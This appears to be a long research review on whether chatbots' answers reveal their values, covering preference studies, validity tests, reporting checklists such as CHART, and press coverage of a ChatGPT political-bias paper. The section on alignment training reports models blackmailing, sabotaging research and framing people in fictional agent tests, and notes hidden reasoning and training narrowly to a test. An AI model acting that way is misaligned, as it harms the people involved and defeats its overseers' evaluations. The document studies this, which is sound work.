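These correlations measure whether a model can predict which situations bring out more of a behaviour, not whether self-descriptions can show that one model is more deceptive overall than another. In tests with long tasks, the models received only the opening situation, which makes prediction harder. The models may still have some self-knowledge, because a model's predictions from the exact questions had a small correlation with its own behaviour (+0.12) even after the researchers accounted for how other models behaved.

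### Coherent preferences and what they predict

Better evidence that answers reveal values comes from asking models to choose between outcomes many times. Mazeika and others argued in 2025 that large models have coherent value systems, and that coherence increases with size. The method gives each outcome a number, called a utility, and the wider the gap between two utilities, the more likely the model is to choose the outcome with the higher utility. If the model prefers A to B and B to C, it should usually prefer A to C. A ranking fitted to some of the choices should then predict the rest.

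Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, including saving lives in different countries and adopting different policies. The fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices the researchers had not used to fit them, compared with about 50% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the models choose consistently in this format.

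The researchers then tested whether the preferences motivated the models. They told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund an outcome if it won. The model had ranked that outcome near the top in one version and near the bottom in the other. Three judge models, who couldn't see the prize, preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, which is no better than chance. When the researchers told a model how important it was to perform well, the judges preferred its text 76.8% of the time, which shows that they could detect extra effort.

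Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences are no evidence of an effect on behaviour in other contexts, but their main experiment supports only a narrower conclusion about effort. A model might write equally well for any prize and still follow its ranking when it recommends a charity. They cite work by Slama and others at the UK AI Security Institute that found roughly this result. Models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

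One of their own results also suggests that values can affect effort. When winning would fund a harmful cause, the judges preferred the model's text to one written with no prize only 40.5% of the time. The researchers chose causes that post-training had probably taught models to reject. Such strongly trained aversions may carry over to other tasks more easily than a ranking of countries does.

Chiu and others (2025) looked for links between models' value rankings and risky behaviour. They took 16 values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI, had models choose between two actions in detailed, high-stakes dilemmas, and ranked the values by how often each one prevailed. Blandfort and Pawar list this study, and those by Mazeika and Slama, among work in which values or preferences predicted behaviour in particular settings. A ranking based on choices in detailed situations is closer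 to behaviour than one based on asking a model what matters to it.

A model's answers can also predict its behaviour in some aspects of a task but not others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences that models express in direct questions with their choices in the last round of games, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The two differed most consistently on the model's own earnings. For the partner's earnings and environmental outcomes, the mismatch depended on the game and the model.

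### How the protocol changes the gap

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of the gap between a model's stated and revealed preferences depends heavily on whether the model may decline to choose.

Researchers gave 24 models the 16 values and the dilemmas from Chiu's study. They got a stated ranking by asking the models which of two values mattered more, and a revealed ranking by having them choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

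| Neutral answers allowed | Match between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| In neither part | Varied widely between models |
| Only when comparing values | Much closer for many models |
| In both parts | Near zero or negative for many models |

The figure for Llama 3.1 405B, for example, rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the questions about values.

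An invented example with four values shows how this can happen. In the dilemmas, a model ranks truthfulness first, then privacy, justice and creativity. Asked directly, it prefers truthfulness to each of the others but is indifferent among those three. When forced to choose between two of them, it therefore picks whichever the question mentions first.

| How the model compares the values | Stated order | Correlation |
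|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, values in alphabetical order | Truthfulness, creativity, justice, privacy | 0.20 |
| Forced choice, values in reverse alphabetical order | Truthfulness, privacy, justice, creativity | 1.00 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Truthfulness, then a three-way tie | 0.77 |

The model's preferences are the same in all three rows. Forcing it to choose turns indifference into a ranking, which can make the gap look too large or too small.

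The correlation is higher when neutral answers are allowed, but it covers only the comparisons in which the model chooses one value over the other. Neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of the replies about values, depending on the model. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them leaves only 12 pairs for ranking all 16. A study that reports a correlation of 0.7 should also report how many answers it left out.

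When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many of them hardly chose at all, so the researchers had to rank their values from a few remaining choices. The drop therefore doesn't show that the models acted against their stated values. If an assistant can answer "it depends" in actual use, that answer is part of its behaviour, and a ranking of values may be the wrong way to describe it.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt to see whether its choices would match the ranking more closely. A few models improved, but many got worse, including those in the Claude family. A company can't assume that a chatbot will act on a list of priorities in its instructions, even one the chatbot supplied.

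### Validity tests from economics

Economists have long had to judge answers they can't check. A clean river has no market price, so they ask people whether they would vote for a clean-up at a given cost. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) proposes applying the tests economists developed for such surveys to language models. The last column below applies them to the invented case in which a family wants to hide a father's cancer diagnosis from him.

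| Kind of test | Question for a chatbot study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the task ask what it claims to ask, or could the model be recalling a known test? | Is this a new case or a textbook one? |
| Theoretical validity | Do answers respond to what should matter and ignore what shouldn't? | Does the advice change if the father has said he doesn't want to know? |
| Convergent validity | Do different prompts and formats give the same result? | Does a free-text reply agree with a forced choice? |
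| Criterion validity | Does the model do what it says? | Does it tell the truth when it writes to the father for the clinic? |
| Reliability | Do results survive repetition and a new version? | Does the next version give the same advice? |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the set-up reward telling users what they want to hear? | Does the advice change when the son argues for secrecy? |
| Consequentiality | Does the model behave differently when the stakes seem real? | Does the advice change if the case looks less like a test? |

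A scope test, a kind of theoretical validity test, checks whether respondents value a larger good at least as much as a smaller one it contains. Alexander and Kling used a published survey about water quality in three American river basins. They asked six models to advise a household of four on whether to vote for a clean-up that would cost the household an annual tax for five years. They tried ten tax levels between $20 and $3,000 and collected ten votes at each.

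The share of "yes" votes should fall as the tax rises. The researchers fitted the curve P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^−(α − βt)) to the votes, where t is the tax and α and β are numbers chosen to make the curve fit. When t equals α/β, the exponent is zero, so the chance of a "yes" is half. This tax is the estimate of what the clean-up is worth to the household, according to the model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's votes implied that bringing the local waters up to a certain standard was worth $1,620 a year to a household with an income of $35,000. They implied that doing the same across the whole region, an area about 25 times larger, was worth only $919. The regional clean-up includes the local one, so it should be worth at least $1,620. At a tax of $1,200, Claude would usually recommend voting for the local clean-up and against the regional one.

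This advice is flawed whatever the true value of clean water is. The people in the original survey didn't clearly pass the test either. Their average values were slightly lower for the whole region than for the local waters on all three types of clean-up, although the differences are small enough to be chance. Alexander and Kling hold the models to a higher standard because the models were acting as advisers, and it is a mistake to recommend paying less for more, even if such a preference may be a person's own business.

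Claude Haiku 4.5 failed an even simpler test. It voted "yes" all 600 times in the first round, including at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. Yet when the researchers asked for the most that a higher-earning household should pay, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. The researchers always listed "No" before "Yes", so the constant "yes" may partly reflect a response bias.

The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every theoretical test that Alexander and Kling could score, but their estimates were about four and six times as high as people's. The researchers stress that passing shows that a model's answers are coherent, not that they are correct, and that a model could pass by using a simple rule it had learned. The researchers didn't test criterion validity, which matters most for predicting behaviour, because the models never had to pay.

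A researcher could test honesty in a similar way by asking a chatbot whether a hospital should tell a patient about a drug error that caused no harm, and then about one that caused serious harm. A chatbot that recommends disclosing the harmless error should be at least as likely to recommend disclosing the serious one. A study that finds the opposite shouldn't describe the chatbot as valuing honesty, even if the chatbot repeats the same two answers many times.

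### How far alignment training carries over

A few good answers would reveal much more about a model if alignment training reliably changed its behaviour in every situation. Kutasov and colleagues studied when training has such broad effects, mainly by testing older Claude models in three fictional scenarios where an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

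The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. This reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on replies that also reasoned about ethics reduced the rate to about 3%, and using a larger set of these replies reduced it to about 1%. The team got the same improvement from a dataset about 28 times smaller, in which users faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave them thoughtful advice. None of those conversations required the AI to act on its own.

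This is encouraging for studies that ask chatbots for moral advice, because it shows that training a model to advise well can change what it does as an agent. It doesn't show that every model that gives good advice will act well. The training used many examples that Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's principles, and an outside researcher who gets one thoughtful answer doesn't know whether similar training produced it.

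The team also found that, among experimental models it had trained on documents about Claude's principles, those that scored better on open-ended questions about the principles blackmailed less often. All of these models had received related training, so more or better training may have improved both their answers and their behaviour. The link between the two could be weaker among models from different companies.

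The same model can behave differently depending on the role it is given. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a version of the sabotage test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Companies that build products on a model often give it a different name and their own instructions, so answers collected under the name Claude may not predict how those products behave.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over widely, which is compatible with Lindsey's claim that training often does not. If such failures are common, good answers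 to moral questions may show only that training worked for that kind of question.

Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Researchers who read a model's explanation may therefore see less of how it reached its answer.

Other work from Anthropic's research programmes offers mixed evidence. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different principles, then gave both identical alignment training. The models adopted different values. Two chatbots could therefore answer alike on subjects their alignment training covered and differ elsewhere. On the other hand, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best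 methods also worked in longer conversations and on a test the agents hadn't trained for. Researchers already knew how to measure these problems, which may have made them easier to fix.

A model can also do well on a test because its developer trained it on similar cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero after Anthropic trained it on scenarios like those in the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with broader methods. A researcher who gave both models only the blackmail test would have seen almost no difference between them.

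## What peer review and reporting guidelines check

Editors and peer reviewers can question a claim about a chatbot's values before it is published, but they need to know which chatbot the authors questioned, how, and what it replied. An audit of early medical studies found that authors often left out much of this.

### What 137 studies reported

Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, searched three databases on 27 October 2023 for studies of chatbots' health advice. They screened 7,752 records and kept 137 studies, leaving out letters and editorials. All but two of the studies tested ChatGPT. Only one fully described the model version. None gave all the details about the model and its settings that Huo and colleagues looked for, and 36 gave none of them.

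| Detail | Studies that gave it, out of 137 | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Full model version | 1 | "ChatGPT" covers many releases, which can answer differently |
| Temperature | 2 | It affects how much the answers vary by chance |
| Date of the queries | 54 | It helps to identify the release if the version is missing |
| Number of chat windows | 32 | Earlier questions in the same chat can affect later answers |
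| Number of queries | 48 | A result may depend on one answer or on hundreds |
| Repeated queries as a check | 3 | A single answer may be unusual |
| Full prompts | 93 | The wording may have suggested the answer |
| Full answers | 65 | Readers can check the authors' scores and interpretations |
| Whether raters knew which chatbot wrote an answer | 16 | Raters may favour a chatbot they like |

Some of these omissions are easier to excuse than others. People who use ChatGPT's public website can't see its temperature, so many authors had no figure to report, but they could have said they used the website. In another 59 studies, the authors stated whether they had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which differ greatly in ability, but not which release. Huo and colleagues also write that authors seldom shared their transcripts. That is too harsh about the prompts, which two-thirds of the studies gave in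 full.

The most serious gap for claims about values is in how investigators decided what counted as a good answer. In 89 studies, they relied on their own judgement and cited no source, while only 21 studies used clinical guidelines. A high score in one of those 89 studies means that the chatbot's answers matched the investigators' judgement, but readers can't tell whether other physicians would have shared it.

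### The CHART checklist

After leading the audit, Bright Huo led a much larger group that turned the findings into a reporting guideline, a list of what authors should include in a paper. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group made this guideline, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART).

CHART's developers took 120 possible items from the audit and invited 1,043 people, including clinicians, AI researchers, journal editors and patients, to rate them. Of these, 531 voted in both rounds and could see the first round's results before voting again. A panel of 48 settled the list in three four-hour meetings. Researchers who had written earlier chatbot studies then tested it on ten published papers. *JAMA Network Open* published CHART on 1 August 2025, and other medical journals published it too. It has 12 items,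 divided into 39 subitems.

An invented study shows how the items work. Two palliative-care physicians write 20 questions as if from relatives who want to hide a terminal diagnosis from a patient. They ask a public chatbot each question once, and it recommends telling the patient in 18 of 20 answers. They call their paper "An Honest Machine" and conclude that the chatbot values honesty and is aligned with medical ethics.

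| CHART item | What authors should report | What the two physicians write |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Title and abstract | That the study assesses a chatbot | They add the subtitle "An assessment of a chatbot's health advice" |
| 2. Background | The reason for the study, its aims and its audience | Families already ask chatbots such questions |
| 3. Model identifiers | Name, version, release date, and whether the model is open or closed | Version 4.1, released in January, closed |
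| 4. Model details | Whether anyone modified the model for the study | Nobody did |
| 5. Prompt engineering | The prompts, who wrote them and how | The authors wrote all 20, with no help from families |
| 6. Query strategy | Route of access, date, place, use of separate chats, and all the answers | Public website, 3 March, Leeds, a new chat each time, answers in an appendix |
| 7. Performance evaluation | The standard for a good answer, who rated the answers, and whether they knew the source | Telling the patient counts as correct; both authors rated, knowing the source |
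| 8. Sample size | How the authors chose it | They wrote as many questions as they had time for |
| 9. Data analysis | Statistical methods, including any check of reproducibility | A percentage, with no repeated queries |
| 10. Results | Agreement with the standard, deviations from it, and harmful or biased answers | 90% agreement; two answers left the decision to the family; none was harmful |
| 11. Discussion | Related evidence, strengths, limitations and implications | One chatbot and a small sample, so more research is needed |
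| 12. Open science | Interests, funding, ethics, protocol and data | No funding, no protocol, data in the appendix |

The physicians have now responded to all 12 items, which has made their paper much better. Readers can see that the whole result depends on 20 answers from one day, scored by the people who wrote the questions. But the paper's title and conclusion have not changed.

### METRICS and the call for repetition

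An earlier checklist, METRICS, also grades a study's quality. *A Preliminary Checklist (METRICS) to Standardize the Design and Reporting of Studies* (Sallam, Barakat and Sallam, 2024) bases it on 34 papers about chatbots in health care and education. Its nine themes cover the model and its exact settings, the evaluation method, the dates, the source of the questions, the range of topics, random selection of questions, the role of individual raters, the number of queries, and the wording and language of the prompts. Raters score each theme from 1 to 5. The 34 papers averaged 3.0 and scored lowest on random selection.

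METRICS includes random selection, which CHART doesn't mention. Random selection is useful because the two physicians could easily have chosen, without meaning to, 20 cases in which honesty was the obvious advice. METRICS also lists the model's exact settings, whereas CHART covers a model's parameters mainly when researchers have built or modified it.

The grades are less dependable. Three people agreed on the themes, and two of them did the scoring. The team searched for papers up to 11 November 2023 and submitted their article eight days later. They gave the "Model" theme the highest average score, although their own table lists the settings as unclear in 31 of the 34 papers. They also rated a study's number of queries as excellent if it was above 500, even if each query was a different question asked only once.

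Zhu, Mou and colleagues (2024) address only repetition in *The Evaluation of Generative AI Should Include Repetition to Assess Stability*. They argue that researchers should question a chatbot several times, just as biologists repeat an experiment, and report that many of the manuscripts they had recently reviewed didn't do this. Their example is two studies of an exam in basic life support. ChatGPT failed in the earlier study, where researchers asked each question once, and passed in the later one, where they asked each question three times. The example is weaker than it looks, because repetition makes a score more precise but doesn't raise it on average. A newer model or different prompts may explain the better result.

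Repeating a question reveals more for some questions than for others. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026), five models answered 100 consumer health questions ten times each, at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model, 76% to 99% of the answers were unique in wording, but they averaged 0.94 to 0.97 out of 1 on a measure of similarity in meaning. For questions like these, a single answer usually gives the gist of the others. But two long answers can score as very similar even when only one includes a vital warning. A model's answers can also split much more evenly on moral dilemmas, as GPT-4o's did on the trolley problem.

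### Which claims CHART can police

CHART is most useful for the first of the five levels of claim, "it wrote this once". Authors who follow it report the prompt, the answer, the date and the version. The checklist doesn't include temperature for an unmodified model, although the audit had listed it among the missing details.

The checklist helps somewhat with the second level, "it usually writes this". Authors have to describe "any evaluation of reproducibility", and an accompanying diagram has a box for the number of repeated queries. They can enter zero, but a reviewer who sees the zero can then object to words such as "usually" or "tends to".

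The checklist has no item on varying the task, which a study must do to support a claim about a tendency across situations. It also has no item on construct validity, so a study can claim that a chatbot holds a value without showing that its questions measure that value. Item 7 requires a reference standard, which makes sense for a question about a dose of vitamin D. The two physicians can meet this requirement by declaring the honest answer correct, but that wouldn't show that such answers measure honesty.

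CHART's wording could even add to the confusion about alignment. Under Item 10, authors should report the "alignment" between the chatbot's output and the reference standard. The physicians could write "90% alignment" to mean that the chatbot agreed with them in 18 of 20 cases. A reader who knows the word from debates about AI safety could take it as a judgment of the chatbot itself.

CHART's best protection against inferring a chatbot's values from its answers is item 11, which asks authors to interpret their findings in the light of other evidence and describe the study's limitations. A determined reviewer could use it to demand a new title, but authors can also satisfy it with a paragraph about small samples. It would be unfair to fault CHART for this, because the CHART statement describes the tool as a reporting guideline and not as a means of appraising quality. The group planned to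 review the items every six months until the end of 2026, which would allow it to add one about the strength of conclusions.

CHART also covers only chatbots that summarise clinical evidence or give health advice. Teams that give a chatbot a values questionnaire or a war crimes appeal can reasonably ignore it, but they are more likely than the teams it covers to draw conclusions about values.

### Whether authors follow the checklists

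Nobody appears to have published an audit of whether papers that cite CHART comply with it. The evidence so far comes from individual papers and from audits of other checklists.

*Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram* is a completed form from a study of five chatbots in the *Journal of the Medical Library Association*. The authors gave a page number for the version identifiers, but listed Microsoft's Copilot as "version not specified". They also gave page numbers for their statistical methods and reported zero repeated queries. They marked the reference standard and the protocol as not applicable, and explained that the study had no true reference standard. They collected one set of answers over three months, during which the companies could have updated the free chatbots. A completed form therefore doesn't prove that the record is complete, but this one made the gaps easy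 to find.

Several 2026 studies that used CHART draw careful conclusions. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* warns readers not to treat its results as permanent rankings of the underlying models. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* limits its findings to answers from a five-day period. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a study of mouth ulcers, says it did not treat completing the checklist as validation of its method. It also calls one of its measures "supportive communication/empathy". "Supportive communication" alone is the better name, because the measure describes a quality of a text.

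CHART may have encouraged this caution, or cautious authors may be more likely to use CHART. The studies also closely resemble the one on vitamin D, with similar scores for safety, accuracy, empathy and readability, so a checklist could make a familiar design easier to repeat. It also takes less work to disclose a weakness than to fix it. The bacterial vaginosis study, for example, recommends repeated queries for future research, which Zhu and colleagues had asked for two years earlier.

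An audit of radiology studies gives little reason to expect reporting to improve quickly. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 246 studies published up to the end of 2024. Only 27.6% gave the exact model version, and 16.7% mentioned temperature or similar settings. None of the details about the model or its settings was reported significantly more often after 25 July 2024, when the first of two relevant checklists came out, and the share of papers with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%.

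This was a hard test for the checklists because the later group covers only about five months, and many of its authors had probably finished their research before either checklist existed. The audit shows that publishing a checklist didn't change the field immediately, but it doesn't measure how well authors comply when a journal requires one.

### Journals that turn studies away

A journal can also refuse a kind of study outright, as *JAMA Network Open* did with comparisons between versions of a model. Other editors have stated a preference rather than a firm rule. Alanoğlu, Tulgar and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* that the *Turkish Journal of Anaesthesiology and Reanimation* would not favour studies that repeat existing knowledge, lack clinical relevance or follow a short-lived trend. They compared the glut of AI papers to the one on COVID-19.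 The same issue included a test of an AI model on questions in the style of an anaesthesiology exam.

The editors promised to prioritize work that is open about its limitations or questions the role of AI, and said they would welcome conceptual and philosophical studies if the methods were good. This could reduce the number of exam-style papers and bring in more papers about what chatbots value, which reviewers will find harder to judge than exam scores.

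### Different routes into print

Many claims about chatbots never go through the kind of review CHART was written for. The table describes common practice, but individual journals differ.

| Route | Who sees it before publication | Who checks the technical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Article in a medical journal | Editors and usually two or more outside reviewers | The reviewers, if any of them know about language models |
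| Letter to a medical journal | Often only the editors | Often nobody with technical training |
| Article in a US law review | Law students, who select articles and check the footnotes | Colleagues who comment on drafts |
| Working paper | The author and perhaps a seminar audience | Readers, after release |
| Preprint | Staff or volunteers who screen for obvious problems | Readers, after release |
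| Interview or chatbot text printed as an editorial | The editor | The editor |

Student editors often check footnotes very thoroughly, but a footnote can be accurate and still provide no evidence. For example, a student who checked Engel and McAdams's citation of Judge Newsom on training data would have found the claim in his opinion but no measurement to support it. Legal scholars criticise one another's work in public, though often only after publication.

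Preprints allow the same open criticism, but newspapers may report the findings before any criticism appears. In a preprint about the US medical licensing exam, researchers wrote that ChatGPT performed "at or near the passing threshold" on all three parts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2023) quoted this sentence and noted that the study hadn't been peer reviewed, but it still told readers that ChatGPT had passed all three parts.

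An editor can print a chatbot's words with no outside check. *Annals of Family Medicine* received and accepted an editorial titled *Why ChatGPT Should Not Be Used to Write Academic Scientific Manuscripts* (2023) on the same day, 20 March 2023, with ChatGPT-4 listed as its author. The journal added that it would never again allow a chatbot as an author. The text is evidence only that ChatGPT could produce an argument against researchers using it to write papers, but anyone who took the byline literally could conclude that ChatGPT disapproves of the practice.

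Peer review doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion. Some of the best-known criticism of these studies, such as the public rebuttal of a paper on ChatGPT's "liberal bias", came only after publication.

### Models that disappear before publication

Better reviewing can't do much about the age of the results. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) summarises a study in *BMJ Open* in which researchers questioned five chatbots in February 2025. They used prompts designed to push the chatbots towards misinformation and found 49.6% of the answers problematic. The study came out 14 months later, in April 2026, and a reader could easily have assumed that the figure described the chatbots available then.

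Some models can't be tested again. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that 10 of the 15 models it names were no longer available on 17 August 2026, shortly before the paper came out.

Faster review would help only a little. *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), the version of CHART in *BMJ Medicine*, went from submission to acceptance in six weeks, but its literature search dated from October 2023, 21 months before CHART appeared. More demanding reviewers can also make the problem worse. Zhu and colleagues point out that if reviewers ask for repeated queries, the company may already have upgraded the model. The authors must then mix answers from two versions or start again.

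### What reviewers know about models

Editors usually choose reviewers who know a paper's subject. An expert in palliative care can tell whether advice to a dying man's family is humane, but may not know that post-training shapes how a chatbot talks about honesty, and so has less reason to ask whether a chatbot's answer reflects a stock phrase or the wording of the question. Huo and colleagues suggest that the clinicians who write these papers may lack access to expertise in machine learning, and the same is probably true of many reviewers.

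Researchers in software engineering have higher expectations. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) describes a survey in which 87 of 89 participants called naming the model essential, and 82% stressed the exact version. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises researchers to report the model's configuration and the date of the study, and to save the raw outputs. Practice in the field still falls short of these standards, and one survey participant complained of rarely seeing exact prompts.

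Technical reviewers would catch many of the omissions in the audit. They might not object to inferring values from a chatbot's answers, because AI researchers have done it too, for example when they claimed that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Judging such a claim also requires understanding construct validity. An editor would therefore want reviewers with expertise in medicine, language models and measurement for a single paper, and with thousands of papers to review, few editors are likely to find them every time.

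### Old studies as records

A study of a retired model can still be useful as a record of what people were being told at the time. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) tested whether four models told people what they wanted to hear about dementia care, and describes itself as a "historical report" of a study conducted in April 2026. If a family acted on bad advice that month, such a record could help establish whether the advice was typical. Later researchers could also give the same prompts to new models to see what had changed, as Chandak and colleagues did with GPT-5.2 and its successor.

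A record of which model was tested is more useful when it identifies a specific release. The dementia study lists one model as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which identifies a dated release, and another as "mistral-large-latest", a label that can refer to a different model after each update. The authors acknowledge that the listed identifiers may not exactly match the models they tested.

If researchers have the original answers, they can correct a study after its models are no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* re-examines seven claims and assumptions from its authors' own study, which had asked language models to describe the structure of prompts. Only one was still strongly supported. The study had kept all 293 raw outputs, and every problem was found without collecting new data. Nobody could do the same for most of the early health studies, because only 65 of the 137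 published the chatbot's answers in full.

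## What professionals and the public come to believe

Most people who hear about a chatbot study learn of it from a press release, a headline or a colleague's post, and never see the prompts or the answers. The claim is often exaggerated by the time it reaches them. A 2023 paper on ChatGPT's politics is a useful example because the steps from its data to the news coverage are unusually easy to trace.

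### From 62 propositions to a headline

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, gave an OpenAI model all 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test in a single prompt. For each one, the model had to give its own choice, then an average Democrat's, then an average Republican's. They ran the prompt 100 times, shuffling the propositions each time, and averaged the answers.

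Across the 62 propositions, the model's own answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the answers it gave for Democrats and −0.12 with those it gave for Republicans. The second figure is close enough to zero to be chance. The model's own answers also correlated strongly with those it gave for supporters of President Lula in Brazil (0.97) and of the Labour Party in Britain (0.98).

As a check, the researchers had ChatGPT write 62 statements with no political content, and its own answers to them matched both parties' answers about equally well. This is a weak test. One of the statements was that people prefer a comfortable bed to a hard floor, which almost any two people would agree about.

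No real Democrats or Republicans took part, so the correlations show only that the model's own answers resembled those it gave when impersonating a Democrat. The impersonations may be inaccurate. When impersonating an average Republican, the model agreed more strongly that globalisation should serve humanity rather than multinational companies than when impersonating an average Democrat (2.41 against 2.01 on a scale from 0 to 3), but as a radical Republican it mostly disagreed (0.81). Real Republicans might answer like either of these characters, and the study doesn't show which.

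Motoki and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT has a "significant and systematic political bias" towards the Democrats, Lula and Labour. They warned that such bias could affect elections, although they had no data on voters.

The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, announced the paper on 17 August 2023 and changed "systematic" to "systemic" in its press release. A systematic bias consistently leans the same way, while a systemic bias sounds like something built into the whole product. Phys.org reprinted the release as a news item, *More human than human* (2023), and Acres (2023) used the university's phrase in the headline *ChatGPT shows 'significant and systemic' left-wing bias, study finds*. The news agency IPS, reporting from the United Nations, widened the accusation from one chatbot to the whole technology in *Artificial Intelligence Faces Charges of Left-Wing Political Bias*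 (2023). Chadwick (2023) wrote in Mail Online, under the headline *ChatGPT DOES have a left-wing bias, study finds*, that a scientific study "confirms" what users had suspected since ChatGPT's release.

Lawyers could read the paper's abstract in *More Human Than Human*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professors' blog that later criticised the research on ordinary meaning. Motoki told The College Fix, a news site about American universities, that the evidence and other papers suggested ChatGPT could influence students' political views, "although we do not directly study it". He added that a bias to the right would be equally worrying.

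### What the critics found

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT* offered journalists three experts' opinions of the study. Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI objected that the study had compared ChatGPT's ordinary answers with the answers it gave when playing a part. If the model plays a Republican badly, it can look biased even when its ordinary answers aren't. Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath pointed out that the Political Compass is a popular online quiz, not a validated research tool. Duc Pham of the University of Birmingham accepted the bias as real and attributed it to the training data.

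The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the same 62 propositions to ChatGPT, asking for its opinion without making it choose from a list. They published the results in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* on their blog, AI Snake Oil.

| Response to the 62 propositions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no opinion of its own | 52 | 33 |
| Said it had no opinions, then gave one | 5 | 5 |
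| Answered directly | 5 | 24 |

Both models answered directly about 80% of the time when they were made to pick an option. The political opinions therefore came largely from the forced-choice format, as Röttger and colleagues later found with the same test.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reported that Motoki's team had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that OpenAI offered to programmers, rather than ChatGPT. The team explained this in an online appendix, reasoning that OpenAI had described ChatGPT as based on its GPT-3.5 series, which included text-davinci-003. The press release called the model "version 3.5 of ChatGPT". The blog Birchtree counted 90 mentions of ChatGPT in the paper and argued that the model's real name should have been more prominent.

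But the paper probably had a worse problem than using the wrong model. Birchtree reports that another critic, Colin Fraser, repeated the test on ChatGPT itself and got much the same result. When Fraser changed the order in which the prompt asked for the two parties' answers, the model's own answers agreed with the Republicans' most of the time. The model may have tended to repeat its own answer in the next column, whichever party that column was for. Motoki and colleagues had shuffled the propositions 100 times but kept the parties in the same order, so their repetitions couldn't reveal this. Brookings, an American think tank, had tested ChatGPT four months earlier with more safeguards. It presented each assertion together with its opposite, used a new chat for every query, and checked whether the order of the pair mattered.

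Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that ChatGPT might well express liberal views to users, but that the paper was poor evidence of it. They also checked the Washington Post and Forbes stories about the paper and found no comment from independent researchers in either. In the Post story, *ChatGPT leans liberal*, De Vynck (2023) wrote that the research "suggests" a slant, which is more careful than Mail Online's "confirms". The Post did quote Soroush Vosoughi, a Dartmouth computer scientist, on ChatGPT that month. But the quotation, as given in Dartmouth's *Research shows ChatGPT leans toward liberalism* (2023), is about bias in text from the web. It offers a cause for the finding but doesn't assess whether the finding is right.

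### The sequel on "value misalignment"

In February 2025, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel addressed some of these criticisms in a second paper, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*. They named the exact version, GPT-4-0314, and compared its answers with a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of Americans. They reported a "concerning misalignment of values" between ChatGPT and the average American.

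"Misalignment" here means a mismatch with the average opinion of a population. But GPT-4 was used as a synthetic participant, prompted to answer as a hypothetical average American and told that the answers shouldn't count as its own opinions. Its errors were therefore mistakes about what Americans think and aren't evidence of its own values.

The main statistic is also ambiguous. For 19 survey questions, the researchers calculated how steeply GPT-4's answers rose as left-wing Americans' answers rose. The slope was 0.75, compared with 0.45 for the real average American, which they took to mean that GPT-4 leaned further left. Their 2023 paper had relied on correlations, which suggest the opposite here. The published results imply a correlation with left-wing Americans of 0.73 for GPT-4 (the square root of 0.538) and 0.80 for the average American (the square root of 0.634).

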